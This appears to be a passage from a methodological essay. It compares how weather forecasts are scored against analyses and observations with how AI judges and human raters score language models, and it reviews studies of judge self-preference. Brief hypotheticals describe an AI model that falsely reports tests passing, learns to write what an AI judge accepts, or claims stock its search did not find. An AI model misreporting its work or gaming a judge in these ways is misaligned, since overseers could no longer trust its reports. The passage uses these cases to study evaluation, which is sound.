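The ranking of the same GraphCast and HRES forecasts depends on the reference used to score them. GraphCast's error is 39% lower than that of HRES when both are scored against ERA5, but 42% higher when both are scored against the operational analysis. When each is scored against its own reference, as in WeatherBench 2, their errors are nearly equal, at 0.975 K and 0.956 K.

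A table like this also makes it possible to measure the effect of shared error without knowing the truth. Squaring the four values for HRES and GraphCast shows that switching from the operational analysis to ERA5 raises the mean squared error of HRES by 1.65 K² and lowers GraphCast's by 0.89 K². These changes differ by 2.54 K². Under the error identity, the terms for the accuracy of each forecast and each reference cancel out of this difference, leaving only the covariance terms (including any shared bias). Halving the difference shows that the two forecasts together share 1.27 K² more error with their own references than with each other's, which is larger than the mean squared error of either forecast against its own reference.

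This extra shared error can be called a home advantage. The calculation gives the total for the two forecasts, but not how much belongs to each. The table is consistent with ERA5 and GraphCast sharing all of the extra error, with HRES and the operational analysis sharing all of it, or with any split between the two pairs.

The main part of the study by Van Velthoven and colleagues concerns ensembles, which consist of many forecasts that differ slightly, so a single error can't describe them. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the whole range of forecasts with the reference:

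CRPS = average distance from the members to the reference − ½ × average distance between two members

Lower scores are better, and temperature scores are in kelvin. Suppose three members predict 19, 21 and 23 °C. Any two members are 2.67 degrees apart on average, and half of that is 1.33. If the reference is 20 °C, the members are 1.67 degrees from it on average and the score is 0.33 K. If the reference is 23 °C, the average distance is 2.00 degrees and the score is 0.67 K. Without the second term, an ensemble would do best if all its members predicted the same value. Subtracting that term makes the expected score lowest when the spread of the members matches the real uncertainty. For record heat, the researchers first raise every value below the old record to the record, so only the part above the record affects the score.

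Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's physical ensemble over land in 2022. They defined a record as a value beyond anything in ERA5 for the same place and calendar month from 1979 to 2021. When scored against ERA5, all four AI ensembles predicted record heat and cold better than ECMWF's ensemble. At 48 hours, their scores on records (lower is better) were 18–34% lower for heat and 34–41% lower for cold. The AI ensembles also had better overall temperature scores.

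The researchers then scored the forecasts against the operational analysis instead of ERA5. At 48 hours, three of the AI ensembles now had much worse overall temperature scores than ECMWF's ensemble. Their CRPS, for which lower is better, was 43% higher for U-Cast, 58% higher for ArchesWeatherGen and 61% higher for GenCast-mini. The fourth, Google's WeatherNext 2, had a CRPS 31% lower than ECMWF's. Its developers had fine-tuned it on the operational analysis and started its forecasts from that analysis, while the other three used ERA5 for both. Van Velthoven and colleagues say the contrast is consistent with a home advantage, but they warn that the models also differ in other ways, and that the comparison can't separate the effects of those differences from the effects of training data and starting point.

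For record heat, the three ERA5-based ensembles generally did worse than ECMWF's at the record itself, but most did better again when the threshold was well above it. That could be a real strength of the AI ensembles, but the record thresholds still came from ERA5, so ECMWF's ensemble may have lost points for having a slightly different climate. The sample is also small. In ERA5, only 28 cases over land exceeded the old heat record by two or more standard deviations, and some of those may belong to the same heatwave.

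The two analyses differ even on which extremes happened. The March 2022 heatwave in India and Pakistan is clear in ERA5 but weak in the operational analysis, which tends to have lower peak temperatures over tropical land. Both analyses come from the same centre and were made with versions of one forecasting model about five years apart.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, found the same problem on a much finer grid. ERA5 had about 623,000 record-breaking cases over land in 2022 and the operational analysis had about 796,000, but only 317,000 appeared in both. The researchers tested two AI ensembles that start from the operational analysis, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen. They scored the forecast probability of a record with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between that probability and the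 outcome (1 for a record, 0 otherwise). Against the operational analysis, both AI ensembles beat ECMWF's ensemble at 72 hours, by 24% and 21%. Against ERA5, both scored worse than ECMWF's ensemble at 72 hours but better at 84 hours, when it was daytime over most land.

Most of the AI ensembles' deficit against ERA5 came from records that existed only in the operational analysis. The AI ensembles had given these records a high probability, which counted as a success against the operational analysis but a false alarm against ERA5. They also lost most of their advantage in mountains when the reference changed to ERA5. Wessel and colleagues explain that the operational analysis has a finer grid and shows temperature differences between peaks and valleys that ERA5 smooths out. A model that reproduces those differences is therefore penalized against ERA5, even where its temperatures are correct.

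A version of GenCast trained on ERA5 showed the opposite pattern in 2020, clearly beating ECMWF's ensemble when scored against ERA5 but coming last against the operational analysis. Wessel and colleagues conclude that AI models inherit the biases of their training data. To decide which reference to trust for 2022, they checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations. At 72 hours, WeatherNext 2 beat ECMWF's ensemble on records by 10%, and WeatherGen beat it by 7%. The check favours the AI ensembles, though it isn't fully independent because both analyses had used data from these stations. It also suggests that the operational analysis exaggerated the AI ensembles' lead, although forecasts for a grid box and readings at a single point differ in other ways too.

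The two studies don't fully agree about WeatherNext 2. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it predicted heat records better than ECMWF's ensemble at every forecast range they tested, even when scored against ERA5. Their grid boxes were six times wider in each direction, which averages away much of the mountain detail that lowered the model's score on the finer grid. This may explain part of the difference, though the studies also used different baseline years and forecast ranges.

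Rankings don't always change so much. Biegert and colleagues scored GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi against ERA5 for extreme weather in 2020, and the three models generally did better than HRES. The results were "broadly consistent" when they scored against the operational analysis instead, with GraphCast still ahead of HRES in most cases. Two features of their method make this consistency less surprising.

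Before scoring, the researchers recalibrated every forecast to the reference. For each place and forecast range, they used a statistical fit to turn the forecast value into a set of probabilities, based on the reference values that had followed similar forecasts. This method doesn't penalize a model for always being one degree warmer than the reference. The researchers also changed the models along with the reference. In the second comparison, they started GraphCast and Pangu-Weather from the operational analysis and left out FuXi because no operational version was available. The GraphCast version they used had also been trained on operational data for 2016–2021, which included the test year. The study therefore doesn't show that changing the reference alone would have made little difference.

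Recalibration can remove a large part of the problem when the references differ by a fixed amount. Suppose that forecast X averages 20.0 °C and forecast Y averages 21.0 °C. X has the smaller bias against a reference that averages 20.2 °C (0.2 degrees too cold, compared with 0.8 too warm for Y), but Y has the smaller bias against one that averages 20.9 °C. Recalibrating each forecast to the chosen reference would remove both biases. Recalibration therefore helps show whether a reversed ranking comes from an offset or from something harder to correct.

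Doing the same in an alignment evaluation would be risky. Adapting a weather forecast to an analysis can remove a harmless offset, but a model adapted to an AI judge might learn to write what that judge accepts, including claims the judge fails to check.

Some results also stay the same when the reference changes. When Van Velthoven and colleagues looked only at cases in which a wind record was broken in 2020, HRES had smaller errors than all three AI models under every combination of references. Although neither analysis is the truth, a result that holds against both is less likely to come from the quirks of one.

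### Do AI judges favour their own answers?

A model that grades its own answers is the closest equivalent to own-analysis verification. A judge from the same family, meaning another model from the same developer and line, is a slightly looser equivalent. Researchers have studied self-preference, the tendency to rate one's own output too highly, much more than shared errors in general.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answer 620 medical questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing who had written them. The researchers compared the rank an answer received from the model that wrote it with the average rank it received from the other seven. If the other seven ranked an answer fifth on average and its own model ranked it fourth,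 the difference is one place.

On average, the models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the outside judges did. All eight showed the effect, including those whose answers were among the weakest. Because every judge saw the same answer, its quality alone can't explain the difference. The effect remained when the researchers removed the scoring criteria, and it shrank by only 0.094 places when they told the judges which model had written each answer. In simulated consultations with patients, it was about half as large.

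Earlier studies often measured how frequently a model chose its own answer over a competitor's, which is harder to interpret because a model that writes better answers should choose them more often. Two studies from 2025 tried to allow for this by looking at cases where the judge's own answer was the worse one. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues used tasks with checkable answers, such as maths and code, while Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues used a majority vote of three other language models to decide which answer was better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a judge might still choose its own wrong answer simply because it can't tell the difference. A model that gets a question wrong may also be unable to judge answers to it.

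Their test replaces the judge's wrong answer with an equally wrong one from another model and keeps the competing answer the same. If the judge is only making mistakes, it should choose the replacement about as often as it chose its own answer. The test counts only the extra votes for the judge's own answer as self-preference.

The results of this test varied greatly. On one set of reading questions, Llama 3.1 8B was slightly biased against itself, giving its own wrong answers an average probability of 33.5% and other models' wrong answers about 41%. Without that comparison, the 33.5% would look like strong self-preference. On a set of open-ended instructions, Gemma 2 9B chose its own inferior answers 43.5% of the time and other models' about 21%, so more than half of its apparent self-preference remained. Across the four earlier studies that Roytburg and colleagues reproduced, uncertainty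 accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed the judge's writing style from the experiment. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. The same models then rated all the selections on a seven-point scale. At first, some appeared to favour themselves. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than others', but nearly every other judge rated Kimi's selections highly too. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, the average self-preference was only 0.003 points. This figure excludes two judges whose scores varied little, with at least 81% of their ratings on every criterion falling on two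 neighbouring scores. An analysis that kept all ten judges and let the effect vary by judge also found no significant self-preference.

The judges did respond to labels, scoring the same selection 0.43 points higher when the prompt described it as their own than when the prompt attributed it to another language model, regardless of its actual source. Testers can easily avoid this bias by not telling the judge where an answer came from.

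These findings are compatible with those of Ansari and colleagues, because the medical answers contained wording, structure and clinical reasoning that the same model might favour as a judge, while the story selections contained no original writing. Uncertainty may still explain part of the medical result. A judge that can't tell good answers from bad will rank everything close to the middle, so if weak models are also weak judges, they will rank their own poor answers higher than better judges do, even without any self-preference. Strong models will also seem to favour themselves, because weaker judges push their good answers down towards the middle. This would have little effect on answers of average quality, so it probably doesn't explain why all eight models showed the bias. Applying the replacement test, by checking how each judge ranked other models' answers of similar quality, would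 give a better idea of how much uncertainty contributes.

AI judges can also favour others' answers over their own. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on pairs of answers that seemed equally good. They counted how often a model chose its own answer in both orders, and subtracted how often it chose a particular third-party answer in comparable pairs. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74% of the time, compared with a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19% of the time, compared with 42%. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured others' and three were close to neutral.

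Yang and colleagues used two AI judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to decide which answers were equally good. They counted two answers as equal if the answers' average scores were within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, but the two judges' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average. Three human experts agreed with the classification in about 80% of cases chosen to be difficult. Some of the measured bias could therefore reflect real differences in quality that the AI judges' scores didn't capture.

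The experiments make it likely that AI judges give related models a home advantage in some settings, but the size and even the direction of the effect depend on the model and the task. The experiments measured the quality of answers, and didn't test whether a judge is more likely to overlook deception or rule-breaking by a related model, which matters more for alignment evaluation.

### Reading a table of models and judges

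The calculation that revealed a home advantage in weather forecasts also works for judges. Suppose that models X and Y come from different families, and a judge from each family scores both out of 100:

| | Judge from X's family | Judge from Y's family |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 84 | 74 |
| Model Y | 76 | 78 |

The first judge's scores average 80 and the second's average 76, so the second seems stricter. Strictness doesn't affect the ranking, because it lowers both models' scores. But X leads by 8 points with its own family's judge and trails by 4 with the other, and this 12-point swing is the total home advantage.

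As with the weather table, the numbers can't show which judge is responsible for the swing. If the first judge adds 12 points to its relative and the second is neutral, Y is better by 4. If the second judge is responsible for the whole swing, X is better by 8. If each adds 6 points, X is better by 2. The swing might not come from an error, since one judge may reward thoroughness and the other brevity, and for some tasks both are reasonable. But if the judges disagree about whether a model lied about running a test, one of them must be wrong.

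A single common judge has the benefit of applying the same strictness to every model, but it would hide all this because the tester would see only one column of the table. X would win with the first judge and Y with the second. A review that Ansari and colleagues cite found that OpenAI's models are the most popular judges in medical AI benchmarks. If a benchmark with an OpenAI judge also tests OpenAI's models, it may favor them over the others.

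A developer can somewhat more safely use its own judge to compare two of its own models. If both models share the same amount of error with the judge, both scores are too high by the same amount and the comparison is still fair. But the amount of shared error can change from one version to the next. Meteorologists found this when they added useful observations and their forecasts scored worse against their own analysis.

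A panel of judges from different families reduces the advantage a model gets from being scored by a judge in its own family. If a judge adds 8 points to its relatives' scores, averaging its scores with those of three unrelated judges cuts the bonus to 2 points. A panel with one judge from each competitor's family is fair only if every judge favours its relatives equally, which the results of Yang and colleagues suggest is unlikely. A model whose family has no judge on the panel would get no bonus.

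Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, show that a reference panel can also conceal a judge's bias if it includes related models. They had models judge answers against lists of yes-or-no criteria, with a panel of models as the reference. They then divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own answers by the rate at which it wrongly passed others', so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On HealthBench, a set of health questions, the ratio for a model listed as GPT-120B was 1.00, but it rose to 1.26 when the researchers removed the model's family from the panel. For GPT-5, it rose from 1.54 to 1.67. The judge and its relatives on the panel had presumably made some of the same mistakes, which the original reference counted as correct. Removing the judge's family made almost no difference for the Gemma, Llama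 and Qwen judges.

If a model's relatives are left out when scoring it, each model is scored by a different panel, so differences in the judges' strictness affect the comparison again. In the table, X would get 74 from Y's judge and Y would get 76 from X's judge, which puts Y ahead by 2. But Y's judge gives scores that are 4 points lower on average, and adding those points back raises X to 78, which puts X ahead by 2. Averaging both judges gives the same result, and both methods assume that the two home advantages are equal.

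Testers can publish the whole table so readers can see how much the ranking depends on the judge. If the same model wins in every column, including those of its competitors' judges, a judge's bias toward its own model is unlikely to explain the lead. Errors that all the judges share would still affect every column, for example if they all accept the same invented citation.

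## Scoring against observations

If every analysis or AI judge shares an error, only evidence from outside the models can reveal it. Meteorologists get this evidence from thermometers, weather balloons and satellites. They convert the forecast into the value each instrument would have measured if the forecast were correct, then subtract that value from the actual measurement. They call this a comparison in observation space, and they call the difference a departure. A mistake in any step of the conversion can look like a forecast error.

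### From the grid to the instrument

The observation operator converts a forecast into an expected measurement. For a thermometer, it is mostly interpolation. Suppose a station in a valley, 300 m above sea level, reports 29.1 °C at 15 UTC. The distance-weighted average of the four nearest grid points is 27.0 °C at 12 UTC and 23.0 °C at 18 UTC, so the forecast for 15 UTC is about 25.0 °C. But the model's grid smooths out the valley and puts the ground at 700 m. Air is typically about 6.5 °C warmer for each kilometre of descent, so the 400 m difference adds 2.6 °C. The forecast equivalent is 27.6 °C, and the departure (observation minus forecast equivalent) is 1.5 °C. Without the height correction, the departure would be 4.1 °C.

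Both adjustments are approximate. Interpolating between two times misses any peak between them, and the height correction can have the wrong sign on still nights, when cold air often collects in valleys. Benjamin (2015), in a guide to verifying US weather models, considers surface biases more meaningful in the eastern United States than in the mountainous west because heights are less of a problem in the east.

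Satellite observations need a more elaborate operator. In radio occultation, for example, a satellite measures how much the atmosphere bends signals from GPS satellites. *Use of forecast departures in verification against observations* (Dahoui, Radnoti and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways to compare this measurement with an ECMWF forecast. The first is to calculate the bending angle that the forecast implies, and the second is to convert the measured angle into a temperature. Temperatures are easier to interpret, but the conversion needs a prior estimate of the upper atmosphere. This estimate preferably comes from a short forecast, which would put part of a model back in the reference. Dahoui and colleagues therefore use these temperatures only at heights where the prior has less influence, and recommend the same prior for every model version in a comparison.

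Forecasts being compared must also be scored against the same observations. Benjamin recalls a large apparent difference between two versions of a US model, but one version was scored on twice as many stations as the other because the two used different land-use data. The team withdrew its initial assessment.

### Quality control that depends on the model

Instruments break and stations send garbled reports, so measurements have to be screened. Ramavajjala and Mitra (2023), in *Verification against in-situ observations for Data-Driven Weather Prediction*, assembled more than 700 million hourly readings from 2020. They kept readings that passed checks, such as one for implausibly fast temperature changes. They also discarded temperatures and dew points more than 20 °C away from ERA5, because some regions had too few stations to compare a reading with its neighbours.

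A quality check that rejects readings too far from a forecast probably catches mostly broken sensors when its limit is wide, but a tighter limit can hide the forecast's worst failures. Suppose forecast X is wrong by 1 °C for 980 readings and by 6 °C for another 20, where it missed pools of cold air. Forecast Y is always wrong by 1.1 °C. Y scores better, with an RMSE of 1.10 °C to X's 1.30 °C. Now suppose a quality check rejects every reading more than 5 °C from a short forecast by X's model, which also missed the cold air. The check removes those 20 readings, so X's RMSE falls to 1.00 °C and X scores better than Y.

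This circularity is easy to miss in a study's description of its data. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) describes its station scores as "independent of reanalysis", but its quality control includes a check for outliers relative to ERA5. The reanalysis can also affect the scores through the definition of an event. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) scores forecasts at weather stations but takes its thresholds for extreme rain from ERA5, because some stations lack long records. Wessel and colleagues avoided this in their station check by defining records from each station's own history. They found that 50–52% of the station records were higher than anything in the two AI ensembles, while 62–63% were higher than anything in ECMWF's ensemble.

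An AI evaluation would have the same weakness if testers threw out human labels as obvious mistakes whenever a strong model disagreed with them. The testers would be most likely to discard the cases that the model gets wrong.

### Allowing for error in the observations

According to Mittermaier (2015), meteorologists usually treat observations as the absolute truth and blame any mismatch on the forecast. But if their errors are independent and neither has a bias, the error identity loses its covariance term and leaves two parts:

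average of (o − f)² = forecast error variance + observation error variance

Subtracting the observation error variance therefore gives the forecast's own error, provided someone knows what to subtract. Suppose forecasts X and Y have RMSEs of 2.5 K and 2.3 K against the same stations, and the typical observation error is really 1.5 K. The corrected scores depend on the tester's guess:

| Assumed observation error | X's error | Y's error | Y's advantage |
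|---|---|---|---|
| 0 K | 2.50 K | 2.30 K | 8% |
| 1.0 K | 2.29 K | 2.07 K | 10% |
| 1.5 K (correct) | 2.00 K | 1.74 K | 13% |
| 2.0 K | 1.50 K | 1.14 K | 24% |

A wrong guess doesn't change the ranking, because it lowers both mean squared errors by the same amount, but it does change how large the improvement looks. A guess of 2.4 K would make Y's error variance negative, which is impossible, so that guess must be too high.

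Observation error affects scores most at short range. With an observation error of 1.5 K, a forecast whose true error is 1.0 K scores 1.80 K, and one whose true error is 3.0 K scores 3.35 K. Cutting the true error by a tenth would lower the first score by 3% and the second by 8%. Dahoui and colleagues say that forecast errors are typically much larger than observation errors beyond 48 hours. Scores against stations are therefore least sensitive to forecast improvements in the first two days, when own-analysis scores are also least trustworthy.

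Much of the observation error at a weather station may be representativeness error, which a better instrument can't remove. If representativeness error is typically 1.4 K and the thermometer's own error is 0.5 K, the two combine to about 1.5 K. Benjamin notes an extreme mismatch in scale, where some instruments that measure heat and moisture fluxes sample a patch of ground about 1.5 m wide, while even a fine model grid has boxes 3,000 m wide. Magnusson (2025), in *Machine Learning in NWP*, lists representativeness errors alongside biases and actual forecast errors as the sources of ECMWF's short-range temperature error against observations.

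One way to estimate the total is to compare two stations in the same box. If their errors are unrelated, the average squared difference between their readings is twice the observation error variance. Stations that typically differ by 2.1 K would each have an error of about 1.5 K. Two stations in the same valley would give an estimate that is too low, because both differ from the box average in the same way.

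Rain and cloud forecasts raise another problem of scale, because a small error in location can count twice. Suppose 20 mm of rain falls on one town, but the forecast puts it over the next. The forecast is wrong by 20 mm in both towns, while a forecast of no rain would be wrong in only one. *Scale-dependent verification of precipitation and cloudiness at ECMWF*, by Lledó and colleagues, illustrates this "double penalty", which favors forecasts that smooth out the features users want to know about.

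For yes-or-no events, Wessel and colleagues used a version of the Brier score that allows for observation error. Where ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analysis differed on whether an extreme occurred, this score treats the difference as random misclassification. With this correction, the AI models beat ECMWF's ensemble on extremes whichever analysis served as the truth. But the differences weren't entirely random, especially in mountains, so the correction may remove some real information about which forecasts are better.

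### Uneven coverage

Suppose two regions of equal size have 90 stations and 10 stations, and two forecasts have these RMSEs:

| | Region with 90 stations | Region with 10 stations | All stations weighted equally | Both regions weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast X | 1.5 K | 3.0 K | 1.71 K | 2.37 K |
| Forecast Y | 1.7 K | 2.0 K | 1.73 K | 1.86 K |

X wins if every station counts equally, although it is much worse in half of the area. Averaging within each region first prevents the dense network from dominating the result, but ten stations then supply half the score, so one faulty thermometer among them distorts it more. Ramavajjala and Mitra found this kind of imbalance in real data, with the densest coverage in North America and Europe and much less in the global South.

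Weighting cannot help where there are no measurements. *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026), a benchmark for forecasts of dangerous weather, uses public observations where they exist and ERA5 elsewhere. This is a sensible compromise, but it leaves scores most vulnerable to errors shared by the forecasts and ERA5 where there is the least evidence for detecting them.

### Can assimilated observations test a later forecast?

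ECMWF used to verify forecasts routinely against only a subset of its observations, mainly those from weather balloons, surface stations and buoys. Dahoui and colleagues describe how it extended verification to all the observations that its assimilation system uses. The system already calculates departures (the differences between observations and forecast values) for its short background forecast, so ECMWF applied the same procedure to forecasts up to ten days ahead. This added satellite data with much better coverage, including around 3,000 radio occultation profiles a day. In one comparison of two model versions, departures from satellite measurements showed that the newer version's three-day forecasts had a smaller temperature bias in the upper stratosphere.

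ECMWF also uses these observations to make its analyses, so they aren't always independent of the forecasts being scored. But a forecast that starts on Monday can't have used Thursday's balloon readings, even though Thursday's analysis uses them. Dahoui and colleagues therefore treat forecasts more than 12 hours ahead as independent of the observations used to verify them. At shorter ranges, the assimilation window may include measurements taken after the forecast's start time.

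This independence has limits. Bowler and colleagues note that observation errors that persist over time can become correlated with forecast errors. If a thermometer always reads too warm, Monday's reading warms the forecast slightly, and Thursday's reading then agrees with that forecast more closely than it should. Quality control is a more serious concern because it relies on recent short forecasts. If the model always misses cold air in a certain valley, both the short forecasts and the older forecast under test will miss it, and the check may reject the thermometer that detected it. Dahoui and colleagues consider quality control independent too, because it doesn't rely on the older forecast. That is a good argument for errors that change from day to day, but not for persistent ones.

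An observation is much weaker evidence about an analysis that has already assimilated it. In the earlier thermometer example, assimilation reduced the departure from 2.0 to 1.6 °C, and would have done so whatever the real temperature was. *DANRA* (2025) makes a similar distinction for a Danish regional reanalysis, which assimilates temperatures from weather stations but not their wind measurements directly. A good fit to the winds is therefore more impressive than a good fit to the temperatures. A stricter test would be to withhold some observations from the analysis altogether.

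### The MAUSAM study over India

Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri (2025), in *MAUSAM*, tested seven AI weather models over India, where scoring against ERA5 might be expected to miss more of the forecast error. They compared forecasts of surface temperature and wind for 2022 with ERA5 and with measurements from 458 weather stations. The average size of the errors was 15–45% larger against the stations. They conclude that benchmarks based on reanalysis can overstate forecast skill.

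Some of that gap would appear even if ERA5 were perfect. Suppose a forecast has a typical error of 1.5 K against ERA5 and 1.95 K against stations, which is 30% more. An independent observation error of 1.25 K would account for the whole difference, and a station could easily differ that much from the average over a 25 km box. Gupta and colleagues don't describe a height correction or an allowance for observation error, so the 15–45% gap can't be read as hidden model error.

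A fixed mismatch doesn't explain everything either. If the forecast's error against ERA5 doubled to 3.0 K, the same 1.25 K mismatch would raise the station score by only 8%. But Gupta and colleagues found that the gap widened at longer ranges, and the two errors differed by a factor of about two at 15 days. Errors that the forecast shares with ERA5 should also matter less by then. The gap might come from averaging the two errors over different places and times.

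The station data used as the reference may themselves include model values. Gupta and colleagues obtained them through Meteostat, a service that collects weather records and, according to its *FAQ*, fills in missing observations with model data unless the user opts out. They don't say whether they opted out.

Scoring ERA5 itself against the same stations would be a useful control. If ERA5's error were 1.8 K and the forecast's were 1.95 K, little of the forecast's error would be specific to the forecast. Ramavajjala and Mitra made this kind of comparison for 2020 and found that ERA5's temperatures matched observations less closely in Asia and the global South than elsewhere.

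During the May 2022 heatwave in Delhi, forecasts from ECMWF's AI model missed the highest temperature by 5 K. Gupta and colleagues attribute the miss to the model producing values only every six hours. This is a mismatch in time resolution, but anyone who relied on the forecast for a heat warning would still have been misled.

For rain, model error seems more likely. The AI models predicted too much light rain and too little moderate and heavy rain. Gupta and colleagues used gauge data on a 25 km grid, which removes part of the mismatch caused by a single gauge recording more extremes than a 25 km average. ERA5's rainfall had a similar distribution to the models', so the models probably learned the error from ERA5. Their slight overestimate of total rainfall is less certain, because wind and splashing can make gauges collect too little.

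Comparing models at the same stations avoids many of these problems, but the test conditions still have to match. Ramavajjala and Mitra found that FourCastNet, an early AI model, clearly beat ECMWF's physical model when scored against ERA5 but lost its advantage when scored against station observations. For the station test, however, they also started FourCastNet from a coarser version of ERA5, to imitate the poorer data available in daily forecasting. The lost advantage could come from the new reference, the coarser starting data or both.

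### What an AI evaluation can observe

By analogy with the weather methods, an observation in alignment evaluation would be a record whose errors don't come from the target or the AI judge.

Running tests is the closest equivalent to taking a thermometer reading. Suppose a coding model reports that it has fixed a bug and that all 40 tests pass. The operator records this as a prediction of 40 passes, and the tester runs the tests on a clean copy of the code. If each test fails at random 1% of the time, about a third of runs will have at least one false failure, so the tester should repeat any test that fails. Tests also cover only the cases that someone thought to include, and a model may produce code that passes them without fixing the bug. If the target wrote the tests itself, passing them is weak evidence, much like the improvement in ECMWF's scores from recycled humidity data.

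A failed test shows that the report was false, but not whether the model had evidence of that when it wrote the report. An action log can help with this. If it shows three failures just before the model reported success, an innocent explanation is harder to believe. The operator for a log translates a claim such as "I never opened the payroll file" into entries that should be absent. It must be designed carefully, because a search for the file's name would miss a renamed copy. Entries can also go missing, two programs can share an account, and a log covers only the channels that someone monitors. In a simulated scenario, the log is evidence only of what the target tried to do.

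Resolved outcomes are useful for scoring claims about the future. If a model gives a 70% chance that a shipment will arrive by Friday, the operator is the rule for what counts as arrival. A single outcome reveals little about whether 70% was right. It takes about 84 such forecasts before the difference between 70% and 60% is twice the standard error. Outcomes may also take months, and many questions never get a clear answer. Good forecasts on the questions that do resolve wouldn't show that the model's answers to the rest are honest.

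Human ratings can cover what the other records leave out, such as whether an answer was cruel or misleading. Here the operator is the whole rating procedure, including the instructions, the permitted answers and the rule for combining them. Raters get tired and misread things. If they see only the transcript, a confident false claim can fool them as it can an AI judge.

All four kinds of evidence have representativeness error. A staged scenario is like a single weather station, and the model's behaviour across all its users is like the average over the grid box. If 900 of 1,000 scenarios involve coding and 100 involve medical advice, a simple average mostly measures behaviour in coding, regardless of how people use the model.

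### When raters disagree without making a mistake

A serious objection to treating human ratings as observations is that people can disagree about whether an answer is harmful without any of them being wrong, whereas the air at a thermometer has only one temperature. If harm and honesty depend partly on norms, the spread among raters is not just measurement error, and averaging their ratings doesn't bring anyone closer to the truth.

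*PluriHarms* (2026) supports the objection. It collected 100 ratings for each prompt, along with demographic and psychological information about the raters. Both the raters' traits and the content of the prompts helped explain the judgments, a pattern that carelessness alone would be unlikely to produce.

Most datasets have too few ratings to show this. Suppose three people label an offensive comment, and each mislabels it 10% of the time. They will split two to one in 27% of cases. They will split equally often if nobody makes mistakes but 10% of the population sincerely considers the comment harmless. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) acknowledges this problem in a study of hate-speech labels with three annotators per post. Adding raters wouldn't distinguish the two cases, since both would approach a 90–10 split. Asking the same people again would help, because careless raters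 would often change their answers and sincere dissenters usually wouldn't.

Repeated ratings also show how much to subtract. Suppose the mean squared difference between an AI judge's harm scores and individual ratings is 1.5. If repeat ratings show that 0.3 comes from people being inconsistent with themselves, that 0.3 is observation error. Another 0.7 might come from stable differences between people, which no single score could match. The remaining 0.5 is the judge's mean squared difference from the average rater. Subtracting both the 0.3 and the 0.7 as observation error would leave the same 0.5, but would treat every minority view as a mistake.

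Disagreements between annotators need different remedies depending on their cause. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes operational failures, ambiguous policies and differences in values, using examples from language models that labelled conversations. In one kind of operational failure, annotators disagreed about safe responses to unsafe prompts, although the task was to label only the response. Better checking could fix that. Clearer rules could settle whether an answer that explains how to search for the forbidden information counts as a refusal. Neither would settle disagreements about sexual content that come from different values.

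Even the form of the question can distort the result. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who consider more than one answer reasonable but have to choose one. Suppose 30 of 100 raters consider a comment clearly toxic, 30 consider it clearly not toxic, and 40 would accept either label. If three-quarters of those 40 choose "not toxic" when forced, the result is 40 votes for "toxic" and 60 for "not toxic", even though 70 raters consider "toxic" a reasonable label. A site that relied on the forced votes would wrongly keep the comment if its policy were to remove any comment that at least half of raters would accept as toxic.

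Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't reveal raters' underlying views in such cases, even if the raters make no mistakes. The same 40–60 vote could come from 100 people with firm opinions. The researchers recommend letting raters select every answer they find reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option with clear instructions for its use.

The choice affects which AI judge looks best. In a test on online comments, Guerdan and colleagues had to assume what share of the people who hadn't chosen "toxic" would also have accepted that label. Claude 3.5 Sonnet best matched human decisions when they assumed 20%, but Mistral Small did when they assumed 30%. The final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges chosen by the standard method performed up to 31% worse than those chosen using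 the fuller ratings.

Simple rater error mattered less for choosing a judge in the simulations, because it affected the comparison for every judge. Similarly, weather station errors don't change the ranking of two forecasts scored at the same places. But rater error distorted estimates of how common toxic content was, just as uncorrected observation error distorts a forecast's absolute score.

Replacing human raters with a panel of AI raters would hide much of the disagreement among people. In *StereoTales* (2026), which examines stereotypes in language models' stories, the typical spread of harm ratings was 0.61 points among 23 AI raters and 1.00 among people. The AI raters' closer agreement could come from similar training, so it doesn't show that they are more accurate. On other tasks, AI raters don't agree much. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) reports Cohen's kappa values of 0.47 and 0.48 for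 two pairs of AI safety judges, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. When one label dominates, chance can produce much of the raw agreement. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), one judge matched the others on 59% of labels about warnings in one category, but its kappa was 0.07.

The objection therefore limits what human ratings can establish, but doesn't make them useless. For a question about norms, testers can measure how views are distributed in a stated population and ask the judge to predict that distribution. They still have to decide whose views count and how much objection is enough to call an answer harmful, and they can't settle either question by taking more measurements.

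Many questions about honesty combine facts and norms. Suppose a shopping assistant says a product is in stock after its search found none. The log shows what the search returned, and the warehouse's records show whether the statement was false. Now suppose the assistant recommends a product without mentioning a cheaper one that also appeared in its search. The log can show that the cheaper product appeared, but whether leaving it out was dishonest depends on what a customer is entitled to expect.

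## Keeping evidence that the reference has not used

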